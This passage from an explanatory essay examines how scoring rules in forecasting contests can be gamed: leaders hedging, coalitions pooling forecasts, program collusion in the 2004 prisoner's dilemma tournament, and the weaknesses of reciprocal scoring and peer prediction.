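In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful contest that has used either kind of lottery. They think the randomness is an important reason. It would be hard to explain to the entrant with the best score that someone else had won the draw.

Their own proposal is deterministic. The organizer compares each forecaster's predictions with the average prediction of her most accurate rivals, roughly the top 5%, instead of with what happened. This reduces the role of luck. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 6% chance scores badly when compared with the outcome, but not when compared with the best forecasters' average of 4%.

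Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, using 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions. They scored everyone on some questions and checked how well those scores predicted accuracy on ten others. The new scores predicted accuracy better than ordinary ones did, both in this contest and on data from a US government tournament.

The method seems good at measuring skill. The evidence that it would keep people honest is weaker, because we can't tell from old data how forecasters would have behaved under a different rule. Srinivasan and colleagues proved, under some assumptions about forecasters' errors, that honesty is an equilibrium if the organizer scores people against the true probabilities. The average of the best rivals' forecasts is only an estimate of those probabilities, and the researchers don't prove that honesty is still an equilibrium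 when it is used instead.

### When the leader should hedge

Many people believe that a long enough contest makes all this unnecessary. Monroe and colleagues call that belief folklore and quote Aldous's remark that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'". The quotation is a little unfair to Aldous, who was writing about expected scores and says later in the same article that people who only want to win shouldn't be truthful.

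But the belief is wrong, at least as a general rule. A weak forecaster needs luck to win, so she wants a more variable score. A forecaster who is far ahead can lose only through bad luck, so she gains by *hedging*, which here means moving her forecasts towards everyone else's.

Suppose each of 100 independent events has one outcome with a 60% chance. One forecaster knows which outcome that is, while her rivals know nothing and say 50% every time. An "upset" is an event where the less likely outcome happens.

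| Her report for the likelier outcome | Most upsets with which she still wins | Chance of winning outright |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 44 | 82% |
| 55% | 47 | 94% |
| 51% | 49 | 97% |

By reporting 51%, she gives up most of her expected lead but wins whenever more than half of the events go her way.

Monroe and colleagues prove a general version for a leader with a large advantage. If she knows the likelier outcome of each event has a 90% chance and her rivals say roughly 50%, then with 32 or more events she does better by reporting 70% than by staying close to 90%. Reporting 70% still beats the rivals if there are few upsets, and is closer to the results than 90% if there are many. Because this holds however many more events are added, no near-honest equilibrium exists.

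The gain from hedging can be very small, though. With 32 events and rivals who say exactly 50%, the honest leader loses about one contest in 1,200. Hedging reduces this to about one in 180,000, but worsens her expected quadratic score by 0.04 on every event. If she cares even slightly about her score, she should stay honest. The forecaster in the table also has little to gain in a longer contest, since with 1,000 events she wins over 99.9% of the time without hedging. The theorem disproves the folklore, but hedging is probably a practical concern mainly in contests of moderate length, where the leader has an advantage but still has a significant chance of losing.

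#### When forecasters stay roughly honest

The same paper gives conditions under which two competitors will report something close to their beliefs. Each must be quite unsure of the other's forecasts and of the outcomes, and each must have a real chance of winning without being a heavy favourite, which means a chance of roughly 20% to 80%.

In a close race, each extra fraction of a point raises a forecaster's chance of winning by about the same amount. Maximizing that chance is therefore nearly the same as maximizing her expected score, which she does by forecasting honestly. If the race stays close, the possible distortion in her forecasts shrinks as the number of events grows. But if one forecaster is better than the other, adding events also makes the race less close, so the result can eventually stop applying.

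It also covers only two people. In a larger field, a good forecaster has to beat the highest score among all the others, which is likely to be a lucky one, so she again has a reason to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues expect this to be the usual situation in real contests, and Landgraf's win is consistent with this. They suggest showing less on the leaderboard during a contest, so that people don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind. They also conjecture that an ordinary contest with enough events will usually pick one of the best forecasters, even if the forecasts are distorted.

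### Better averages from worse forecasts

An organizer who wants good forecasts may not want everyone to be honest. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer studied contests to guess a number, such as next month's sales, where the closest guess wins. They found that the average of the competitors' strategic guesses is more accurate than the average of their honest ones.

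The reason is that forecasters share some of their information. Suppose ten forecasters have all read the same public report, and each has also done some research of her own. The report and each person's research are equally reliable, with independent errors of variance 1. An honest forecaster gives her two sources equal weight. But the average of ten honest guesses then gives the public report half the total weight, although it is only one of eleven sources.

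Competition leads forecasters to rely less on information that everyone has. If each forecaster puts 70% of the weight on her own research, her mean squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.58, but the error of the group's average forecast falls from 0.275 to 0.139.

This is an advantage if the organizer takes a simple average. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts already outperform simple averages and can make use of honest reports. In the example, an organizer who has read the public report could work out each person's own estimate from their honest guess and weight all eleven sources equally. The mean squared error would be 0.09, lower than with either average. With strategic guesses, the organizer could do this only if she knew how much each person had exaggerated.

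## Collusion: the 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament and pooled forecasts

Landgraf won his basketball contest by predicting what his rivals would do, but entrants can also win by colluding with some of their rivals. The best-known case is a 2004 tournament for computer programs that play the prisoner's dilemma.

In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The tournament used these payoffs:

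| Player's move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting always earns more in a single round, but if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. In the iterated version, the same two players play many rounds, so each can punish the other for defecting. Each program plays a match against every other program and one against a copy of itself, and the highest total wins. A program's total therefore depends heavily on which other programs have entered.

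The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two such tournaments in the 1980s. A simple program called tit-for-tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) revisits the second.

Graham Kendall, a computer scientist at the University of Nottingham, reran the tournament for its 20th anniversary and received 223 entries. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), the University of Southampton team that won, describe two rule changes in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. The organizers invited researchers to enter more than one program, and they added noise, a small chance that a program's chosen move is switched to the opposite one. The same programs also competed in a league without noise.

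### How the Southampton programs won

Southampton entered 112 of the 223 programs, in four teams of 28. (Grossman's Wired report, *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (2004), said Southampton entered 60.) Each team had a leader and helpers, and only the leader was supposed to win.

The programs had no way to communicate except through their moves, so each opened every match with a fixed sequence that served as a password. After that:

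- A helper that recognized its leader cooperated for the rest of the match, while the leader defected.
- Two helpers that recognized each other both cooperated.
- A helper that met an outsider defected for the rest of the match.
- A leader that met an outsider made two cooperative moves and then played an ordinary strategy, such as tit-for-tat.

Suppose a match lasts 200 rounds, the password takes seven of them, and there is no noise. The remaining 193 rounds are worth the following:

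| Match | Points for each program |
|---|---|
| Leader against helper | 965 for the leader, 0 for the helper |
| Two programs that cooperate throughout | 579 each |
| Outsider against helper, both defecting | 193 each |

The leader scores 386 points more against a helper than against an ordinary cooperative program, while an outsider scores 386 points fewer. Each helper that replaces a cooperative program therefore puts the leader 772 points further ahead of each outsider, and half of that comes from lowering the outsider's score.

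In the league without noise, Southampton's programs took the top three places. Slany and Kienreich, two rival entrants, reproduce the scores in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. The winner scored 117,057 points, 16% more than the best outsider's 100,611. Many of the helpers finished at the bottom of the table. In the noisy league, a Southampton leader that played tit-for-tat against outsiders won by 13%.

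The helpers probably also changed how the outsiders ranked against each other. The top outsider was GRIM, a standard program that cooperates until its opponent defects once and then defects forever. This suited a field in which half the entries would never cooperate with an outsider. Slany and Kienreich had entered a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which lost points by trying to restore cooperation and finished 7 points behind GRIM. They blame the Southampton helpers, which is plausible, but they are not neutral about their own entry.

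#### Recognizing a teammate despite noise

If one move in ten goes wrong, two programs with a plain seven-move password will both send it intact only 23% of the time. Southampton therefore used an error-correcting code, which lets a program recognize the password even if one of the seven moves is wrong and raises the figure to 72%. For the next year's contest, the team switched to a 15-move code that tolerates three wrong moves, which raises it to 89%.

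Rogers and colleagues tested the longer code in simulated tournaments with 18 standard programs, one leader and four helpers. The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders but averaged 2.57 points per round, compared with 2.10 for an ordinary tit-for-tat program in the same tournaments. One of the five team members won 96% of the tournaments.

The helpers also did well, averaging 2.29 points, more than any outsider. Noise makes it hard for ordinary programs to keep cooperating, because one accidental defection can set off a series of retaliations. Helpers that had recognized each other ignored such accidents, and they gained more from this than they gave up to their leader.

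### Was it cheating?

Kendall told Grossman that the rules didn't forbid Southampton's approach. He acknowledged that multiple entries made it hard to tell whether the programs would have beaten tit-for-tat in the original contest, and he thought it would be impossible to prevent collusion. The university stated openly at the start of its announcement, Lewis's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (2004), that the solution allowed agents "to collude, rather than compete with each other".

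Slany and Kienreich also considered collusion legitimate, since the call for entries explicitly allowed cooperating strategies. They had tried to enter a leader and more than 10,000 helpers, but the organizers admitted only one of the helpers. They estimate that with all the helpers, their leader would have scored about 10.1 million points, compared with 2.1 million for Southampton's best program.

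Others thought the result showed little about cooperation. *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, called the scheme a clever trick but pointed out that the helpers had no incentive to take part. A helper that betrayed its leader and played tit-for-tat with everyone else would score better, so the arrangement should collapse if each program tried to maximize its own score.

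In the comments on Bertram's *Iterated PD* (2004), a Crooked Timber blog post, the economist John Quiggin said Southampton won only because the contest rewarded the top places. The team's average score was apparently low. Another commenter had mentioned soldiers and martyrs as real-life helpers. Patri Friedman said that they use up resources before they die, whereas the team's extra entries used none.

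Quiggin's point is clearly right for the league without noise. A leader and a helper share 965 points in those 193 rounds but could have shared 1,158 by cooperating, so a team paid for each point would have earned less by colluding. In the noisy simulations, the team's average was higher than the best outsider's score, so a team could have done well there even under Quiggin's payment scheme, though it would have done better still without a leader to support.

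The organizer of *The Darwin Game*, a contest held in 2020, set a different limit on collusion, encouraging people to coordinate with one another but treating coordination between one person's own entries as cheating.

### Trying to limit the teams

The organizers limited each institution to 20 programs for the 2005 rerun. By then other researchers had copied the idea. Three different teams were among the top four in the noise-free league, and Southampton won the noisy league again.

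Tsz-Chiu Au's program came third in the noisy league, behind the leaders of two teams. In *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy’s Performance* (2006), he recalculated the results after removing the same number of randomly chosen helpers from each of three teams and ignoring all matches against them. His program overtook the runner-up with three helpers removed per team, and the winner with nine. Each helper removed per team raised his program's average by 3.9 points per match and the winner's by 0.33.

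Au had an interest in this result, and he had entered 20 programs himself. But he also showed that removing his own entries lowered most other programs' averages, which suggests that his programs had been cooperating with other entrants' programs.

Another idea is to hold repeated rounds and eliminate the weakest program after each, so that helpers leave early. This can work without noise, but with noise it can backfire because the helpers score well and the outsiders leave first. When Rogers and colleagues simulated a version that eliminated the program with the lowest total so far, teams of three or more won every time. Eliminating the program with the lowest score in the latest round was more effective, but these teams still won about half the tournaments.

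The 2005 organizers also ran a league with only one entry per team. Slany and Kienreich came second and suspected the winner of collusion, because two of the lowest-scoring programs kept cooperating with it while it defected. They then found that these programs treated the pair's own entry in a similar way. They concluded that there had probably been no collusion, and that the two programs had a weakness that sensible opponents triggered by accident.

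Real collusion can be just as hard to recognize. Slany and Kienreich entered two programs under the name of an invented person, Constantin Ionescu, and the organizers apparently didn't notice. They also proved that no procedure can decide for every set of programs whether the programs are colluding. Crude schemes can still be detected, and Au could identify the helpers in the 2005 results from the way they played.

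### Forecasters who pool their forecasts

A Southampton helper gave up more points than its leader gained. Forecasters who coordinate, by contrast, can raise their combined total, and their forecasts would not look strange to any outside observer.

Suppose an organizer pays each of n forecasters her own score minus the average of the others' scores, which is the Kilgour–Gerchak rule. A coalition of k forecasters has scores that add up to K, and the outsiders' scores add up to R. Each member's score counts once in her own payment, but it also appears in the deductions of the other k − 1 members. The joint payment is therefore

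K − [(k − 1)K + kR]/(n − 1) = (n − k)/(n − 1) × K − k/(n − 1) × R.

The members can't affect R, so they gain by raising K. They keep a fraction (n − k)/(n − 1) of any increase. That fraction is 1 for someone acting alone. It falls to zero if everyone joins, because the payments to the whole field add up to zero.

Suppose two of three forecasters believe that an event has probability 0.6 and 0.8. They agree that both will report 0.7.

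| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Summed quadratic score, reports of 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.84 + 0.96 = 1.80 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| Summed quadratic score, both report 0.7 | 0.91 + 0.91 = 1.82 | 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 |
| Increase in joint payment | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Their summed score rises by 0.02 either way, and they keep half of it. That 0.01 comes out of the third forecaster's payment.

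The two must still share the proceeds. If the event happens, the one who believed 0.6 gains from reporting 0.7, and she must pay her partner 0.09 for each to end up 0.005 better off. If it doesn't happen, her partner must pay her 0.21. The agreement also depends on trust, because each could raise her own expected payment by secretly reporting what she believes.

The pair gain for the same reason that copying the crowd's average can improve a forecaster's score. Whatever happens, the average forecast scores better than the separate forecasts do on average, and the difference equals the variance of those forecasts. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Eliciting Probabilities*, give an example with forecasts of 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If all four forecasters report their average of 0.6 instead, their summed score rises by 0.14 whether or not the event happens.

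### When these gains exist

Arbitrage is economists' term for a profit without risk. Chun and Shachter (2012) applied it to coalitions of this kind in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*. They proved that for a yes-or-no event, every strictly proper scoring rule allows arbitrage if the organizer pays each forecaster her own score and the coalition's members disagree. For events with more than two possible outcomes, they proved the same for three common rules, the quadratic, log and spherical scores.

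If a scoring rule allows arbitrage, the Kilgour–Gerchak relative payment based on it also allows arbitrage for any coalition that includes at least two forecasters but not all of them.

The best common report depends on the scoring rule. Under the log score, the members' combined gain is the same for either outcome if they all report the geometric mean of their odds. Beliefs of 0.6 and 0.8 are odds of 1.5 and 4, whose geometric mean is 2.45, or a probability of 0.71. Two forecasters with these beliefs in a field of 100 on Metaculus would gain a combined 4.9 peer-score points by both reporting 0.71 for the whole life of a question, whichever way it resolved.

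Chun and Shachter also proved that in a large field under relative payment, the most profitable coalition includes half the forecasters, because a larger one has fewer outsiders to take money from. The next table gives the expected gains among 100 forecasters under the quadratic score, assuming their beliefs are independent draws with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Size of coalition | Total gain | Gain per member |
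|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 0.247 | 0.005 |
| 90 | 0.090 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A member does best in a coalition of ten, the square root of the number of entrants, but even then she gains less than a hundredth of a point per question. That is probably too little to make colluding worthwhile on a site where people forecast for fun.

A business could collect this profit more easily. Chun and Shachter imagine a website that accepts people's forecasts and promises to pay them exactly what the organizer would have paid for those forecasts. The website submits the average forecast under each person's name and keeps the difference between what the organizer pays and what it owes its users. It makes a sure profit without knowing anything about the event, and its users need not know that they belong to a coalition.

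The theorems assume that each person's belief stays fixed. In practice, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 might well change her mind when she learns that a colleague she respects believes it is 0.8. If both come to believe it is 0.7, their identical reports are honest, but an organizer who sees only the reports can't distinguish this from collusion.

### What the organizer loses

When both people report 0.7, the organizer can't see that their honest forecasts differed by 20 percentage points. She also can't learn which of them is the better forecaster. Even if she already knew that the one who believed 0.8 deserved three times as much weight, combining their reports would give her 0.70, whereas combining their honest forecasts would have given her 0.75.

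Under the quadratic score, collusion doesn't change the coalition's average, so an organizer who only wants a simple average of all the forecasts gets the same number as before. With relative payment, she also pays nothing extra. Under the log score, the average moves slightly, from 0.70 to 0.71 in the example. The outsiders still have a reason to complain, and Chun and Shachter warn that they may stop participating.

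The coalition has reason to submit its members' average forecast only if it wants a gain without risk. If the website's owner instead wants the highest expected profit, she does best by submitting her own forecast in everyone's name, and the organizer then learns only her opinion.

### Payments that rule out riskless gains

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper payment rule could prevent arbitrage. In *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) found one that does, provided all reports stay some distance from 0 and 1. A forecaster who is almost certain may therefore be unable to report their true probability. The payments can also become exponentially large, which no organizer could afford with many forecasters. Freeman and colleagues also offer rules that prevent arbitrage completely, but these give forecasters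 a weaker incentive to be honest than a strictly proper rule does.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, removed the condition. For a yes-or-no event and quadratic scores, one version of their rule pays each forecaster

her score − (n − 1)² × the score of the others' average forecast − c × the probability that average gave to the outcome,

where c is any positive number. The organizer can add a constant so that nobody has to pay her. A forecaster's own report appears only in the first term, so the rule is strictly proper.

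According to the thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one part of the rule makes a coalition's joint payment depend only on the average of its reports, and the other ensures that changing this average lowers that payment under at least one outcome.

The example with three forecasters shows how the first part works. Suppose the third forecaster reports 0.5. If the other two are honest, the average forecasts in their deductions are 0.65 and 0.55. If both report 0.7, both averages become 0.60. The pact raises the pair's own scores by 0.02 in total, and it raises the summed score of the two averages by 0.005. The rule multiplies this 0.005 by (3 − 1)² = 4, so the deductions rise by 0.02 and cancel the gain. The term with c doesn't change, because the two averages still add up to 1.2.

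The practical problem is the factor (n − 1)², which is 9,801 with 100 forecasters. Suppose a point of a forecaster's own score is worth $1 and the others' average forecast is 0.7. Her deduction is then about $3,920 larger if the event happens than if it doesn't, although her own forecast can't change her payment by more than $1. The organizer could scale all the payments down, but then the reward for accuracy would be a tiny fraction of a cent.

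#### Colluders who accept risk

The rule also doesn't stop colluders who are willing to take a risk. Edwards notes in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) that Neyman and Roughgarden gave an example of forecasters who all raise their expected payments by colluding, and left open whether any strictly proper rule could prevent this.

Two forecasters can then both expect to gain by reporting that an event they consider likely is impossible. In the example with three forecasters, set c to 1 and let the two who believe 0.6 and 0.8 both report 0. Their joint payment rises by 2.1 if the event happens and falls by 2.1 if it doesn't. Since both think the event is likely, the first expects to gain 0.2 and the second 0.5, without any side payments. Under the ordinary relative payment, the same pair would have reported something close to their beliefs.

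To counter collusion, Edwards proposes dividing the forecasters into random pairs after they report and paying each one her score minus her partner's. A coalition can't know the pairs in advance, and two members who are paired together can't jointly gain, because their payments add up to zero.

But this doesn't work either. With an even number of forecasters, each is equally likely to meet any of the others, so her average payment over all pairings is her own score minus the average of the others' scores, as under the Kilgour–Gerchak rule. If there are four forecasters and the two with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.8 both report 0.7, they gain nothing in the third of pairings where they meet each other, but they gain a total of 0.02 in the rest, whatever the outcome. The proof in Edwards covers only coalitions whose members meet each other, and leaves out the pairings in which they take money from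 outsiders.

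## Reciprocal scoring: rewarding forecasters for matching other forecasters

Every payment rule described so far depends on the outcome, so the organizer can't pay forecasters until it is known. That doesn't work for a question such as whether humans will be extinct by 2100, because most of today's forecasters will be dead by then, and nobody will be alive to be paid if the answer is yes. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) argues that this slow feedback makes ordinary forecasting tournaments a poor fit for such questions.

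Some questions never get an answer. In 2020, the US government might have wanted to know how many lives a national mask mandate would save. Forecasters could predict deaths with a mandate and deaths without one, but the difference wouldn't measure the mandate's effect. Governments are more likely to require masks when an epidemic is severe, so a forecaster who believes masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate.

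Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* to ask instead what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately, and to score the forecasts without observing the outcome. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median.

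Reciprocal scoring relies on the hope that the truth will be the easiest answer for forecasters to agree on. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

### When honesty is the best reply

Karger and colleagues illustrate a danger of reciprocal scoring with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer.

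If all three say 0, none of them can do better by changing only her own answer, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true if all three say 100 million or 500 million.

Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the work, that Bob and Charlie know someone will, and that everyone who does the work reaches the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too.

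This argument relies on a prize that requires unanimity. In practice, the researchers score people against a median, which one conscientious forecaster can hardly move. If eleven people in a group of twelve say 0, the median is 0 whatever Anna says. A forecaster therefore needs to believe that most of the other group is working hard and reporting honestly.

She must also believe that the other group is unbiased. If she expects them to be too optimistic about pandemics, she scores best by being too optimistic herself. And she must not be able to agree on an answer in advance with a friend in the other group, which is why Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the groups' membership secret or using more than two groups.

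### An experiment and a policy tournament

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast ten quantities, such as the oil price and New York's temperature, for the end of that month. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, which totaled 1,284 people after exclusions. One group competed for five $100 prizes for accuracy. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people won $100 by lottery.

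| Group | People | Median error score (lower is better) | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

Error scores are standardized so that the control group's mean is 0. The first two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which also included how well people judged their own uncertainty, the group with prizes for accuracy did slightly better (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

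This is good evidence that people will work about as hard to match an accurate panel as to predict the outcome. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize, so the people trying to match them were aiming at forecasts meant to be accurate. The harder case is two groups scored only against each other.

Karger and colleagues tried reciprocal scoring in the summer of 2020 with two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters. The teams spent two weeks predicting US deaths from COVID-19 under 11 policies and two combinations of policies. They didn't communicate with each other, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Together, they expected the combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives that year, about 48,000. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save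 none that year.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because each team was trying to match the other and both could read the same epidemiological models and news stories. One forecast could be checked against reality, and it was too low. The combined median for deaths in 2020 without new policies was about 280,000, while the country reported just under 379,000.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

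The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring on a larger scale in 2022, in a tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, says it applied to questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Their reciprocal scores depended on their predictions of others' answers.

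Asking forecasters for both their own estimate and a prediction of the others' estimates gives them less reason to conform. Someone who believes a risk is 10% can say so while predicting that the others will say 1%. But the score no longer rewards her for thinking carefully about her own estimate.

The participants certainly didn't converge. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, they had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. These were the median forecasts of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100:

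| | Everyone in the group | Top fifth by reciprocal score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% (88 people) | 0.088% (16 people) |
| AI experts | 3% (29 people) | 0.24% (5 people) |

People who were better at predicting others' views gave much lower estimates. Hadshar says this would be a reason to trust the lower estimates if people with better reciprocal scores are also more accurate on long-range questions, but nobody yet knows whether they are.

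A less flattering explanation for the superforecasters' high scores is that they were familiar with how other superforecasters think. They predicted the experts' views no better than the experts did, and got their advantage from predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The result for experts is based on five people.

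Later results haven't settled who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

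### Why paying for agreement fails

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, which economists and computer scientists had already studied for other purposes, such as getting honest product reviews. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) set out one of the classic methods, which starts from the observation that paying reviewers for agreeing with one another can make them lie.

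Suppose, using the numbers in their example, that half of all restaurants are good and satisfy 85% of diners, while the other half are bad and satisfy 45%. A diner who has a disappointing meal concludes that the restaurant is probably bad, but she still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next diner will be satisfied. If she earns money only for agreeing with the next diner, she should say she was satisfied.

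Miller and colleagues instead use her review to make a forecast of another diner's review, and pay her according to how good that forecast is:

1. She reports whether she was satisfied.
2. The organizer calculates the chance that another diner will be satisfied, which is 71% if she was satisfied and 54% if she wasn't.
3. The organizer scores this forecast against the other diner's review, using a strictly proper rule such as the log score.

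If she honestly reports her disappointment, her expected log score is −0.69. If she claims to have been satisfied, the organizer makes a forecast she knows is too high, and her expected score falls to −0.75. So honesty is her best reply if the other diner is honest.

But there is also an equilibrium in which every diner always claims to be satisfied. Each then scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, while a diner who reports a bad meal instead scores ln 0.54 = −0.62. Everyone also does better than under honest reporting, where the average score is −0.63. Miller and colleagues note that the organizer can make the payments add up to zero, so that the diners can't all gain by colluding, but this doesn't make the false reviews any less stable.

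The method also assumes a common prior. The diners and the organizer must agree, before anyone eats, on how many restaurants are good and how often good and bad ones satisfy people. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these numbers from past reviews. That is reasonable for restaurants, but human extinction has no comparable record.

### Answers that are surprisingly common

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to do without the organizer's knowledge. Each person gives her own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The organizer scores the predictions for accuracy and adds a bonus for the answer:

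bonus = ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share).

An answer earns a positive bonus if it is more common than people predicted on average (using a geometric average), even if only a minority gave it. If 40% of people say yes and the average prediction was 30%, the bonus is 0.29 for yes and −0.15 for no, the majority answer.

Honesty pays because people treat their own opinions as evidence about everyone else's. The disappointed diner predicts that 46% of diners will be disappointed, while a satisfied one predicts 29%. She therefore expects disappointment to be more common than the average prediction. With a large crowd of honest diners, her possible bonuses are:

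| Her answer | If the restaurant is bad (79% likely, in her view) | If it is good (21%) | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointed (honest) | +0.38 | −0.73 | +0.15 |
| Satisfied | −0.30 | +0.22 | −0.19 |

If everyone says yes and predicts that everyone will say yes, the bonus is ln(1/1) = 0. Respondents must still share a common prior, but the organizer no longer has to know it.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the method mainly by asking people whether they recognized names and terms, some of them invented. People whose pay depended on their scores claimed to recognize fewer of the invented ones than control groups did. This is encouraging, but strangers answering a survey have little opportunity to coordinate on answers other than the truth.

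### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) studies work such as rating online content or grading other students' assignments, where the organizer can't easily check whether people made an effort. Because each person does many tasks, the organizer can pay two raters for agreeing on the same task, then subtract an amount based on how often their answers to different tasks agree.

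Suppose two raters mark essays as pass or fail, half the essays deserve to pass, and honest raters agree on 80% of the essays. One rater's mark on an essay would match the other rater's mark on an unrelated essay half the time by chance.

| What both raters do | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement on different essays | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say pass | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
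| Mark honestly | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If raters were scored only on agreement, those who always say pass would get 1.0 and honest raters would get 0.8. The subtraction puts the honest raters ahead. A rater with an honest partner also does best by being honest, because always saying pass would score 0 and reversing every mark would score −0.3.

Always saying "pass" is still an equilibrium, since a rater whose partner always passes gets 0 whatever she says. But raters no longer have a reason to prefer it. If both raters reverse all their marks, they earn 0.3, the same as for honest marks, so they have no clear reason to do it.

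The reward shrinks when one answer is much more common than the others. If nine in ten essays deserve a pass, even perfect raters give matching marks to unrelated essays 82% of the time, so they can earn at most 0.18. The incentive to make an effort would be even weaker for a rare event.

### Cheap signals

All of these rules reward agreement, whether people reached it by finding the truth or by looking at something easier. Suppose the two raters don't read the essays and pass only those longer than a page, which are half of them. They agree on every essay and match on unrelated essays half the time, so each earns 0.5. Honest marking takes far more work and earns 0.3.

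Forecasters can drift towards a shared signal without planning to. Suppose everyone has read a public report that estimates 100 deaths, and one forecaster's own research suggests 200. If the two sources are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 150. The other group hasn't seen her research. If its members forecast honestly, they weight the report and their own research equally, and she expects their research to average 150. She therefore expects their median to be about 125, which is her best forecast under reciprocal scoring.

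If the others reason the same way, she should go down to 112.5, and so on towards 100. In the end everyone repeats the report, and nobody has a reason to do research. By contrast, contests where the closest guess to the truth wins lead people to rely less on shared information. Karger and colleagues themselves cite a 2014 proof by Waggoner and Chen that paying people for giving similar answers elicits what is common knowledge among them.

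Their own mathematical model avoids the problem by leaving out shared information. Each forecaster in it cares partly about the truth, with weight α, and partly about the prize for matching others, with weight π. Her best forecast is

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π).

If all her evidence is private and she has no other reason to expect one number over another, both estimates equal what her research found, so she reports that number honestly. But if there is also a public report as reliable as her own research, the equilibrium weight on her research is α/(2α + π), where α is how much she cares about the truth and π is how much she cares about the prize. She forecasts 133 if she cares about them equally, and 109 if the prize matters nine times as much. A bigger prize can therefore make forecasts worse, whereas Karger and colleagues conclude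 that it would increase effort and improve forecasts.

The 2020 policy tournament gives some evidence of how often real forecasters report something other than their beliefs. The platform showed people their own team's median, which they could easily use to guess what the other team might say. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and seven people gave as a reason that their team's median was a good proxy for the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate".

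A good number of the forecasters found the shortcut, but they don't seem to have relied on it much. The seven put the average gap between their beliefs and their forecasts at only 15%. The forecasters also updated their answers repeatedly, which they would have had no reason to do if they had settled on a low-effort equilibrium. However, they had reputations to protect and only two weeks to learn how to exploit the scoring. Professionals who forecast under this scoring for years might behave differently.

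### Knowing better than the group

Even if nobody is lazy, reciprocal scoring penalizes a forecaster for using information the others don't have. Karger and colleagues give the example of someone who has read a relevant article in an uncommon language. If she expects the other group to have missed it, she does best by ignoring it.

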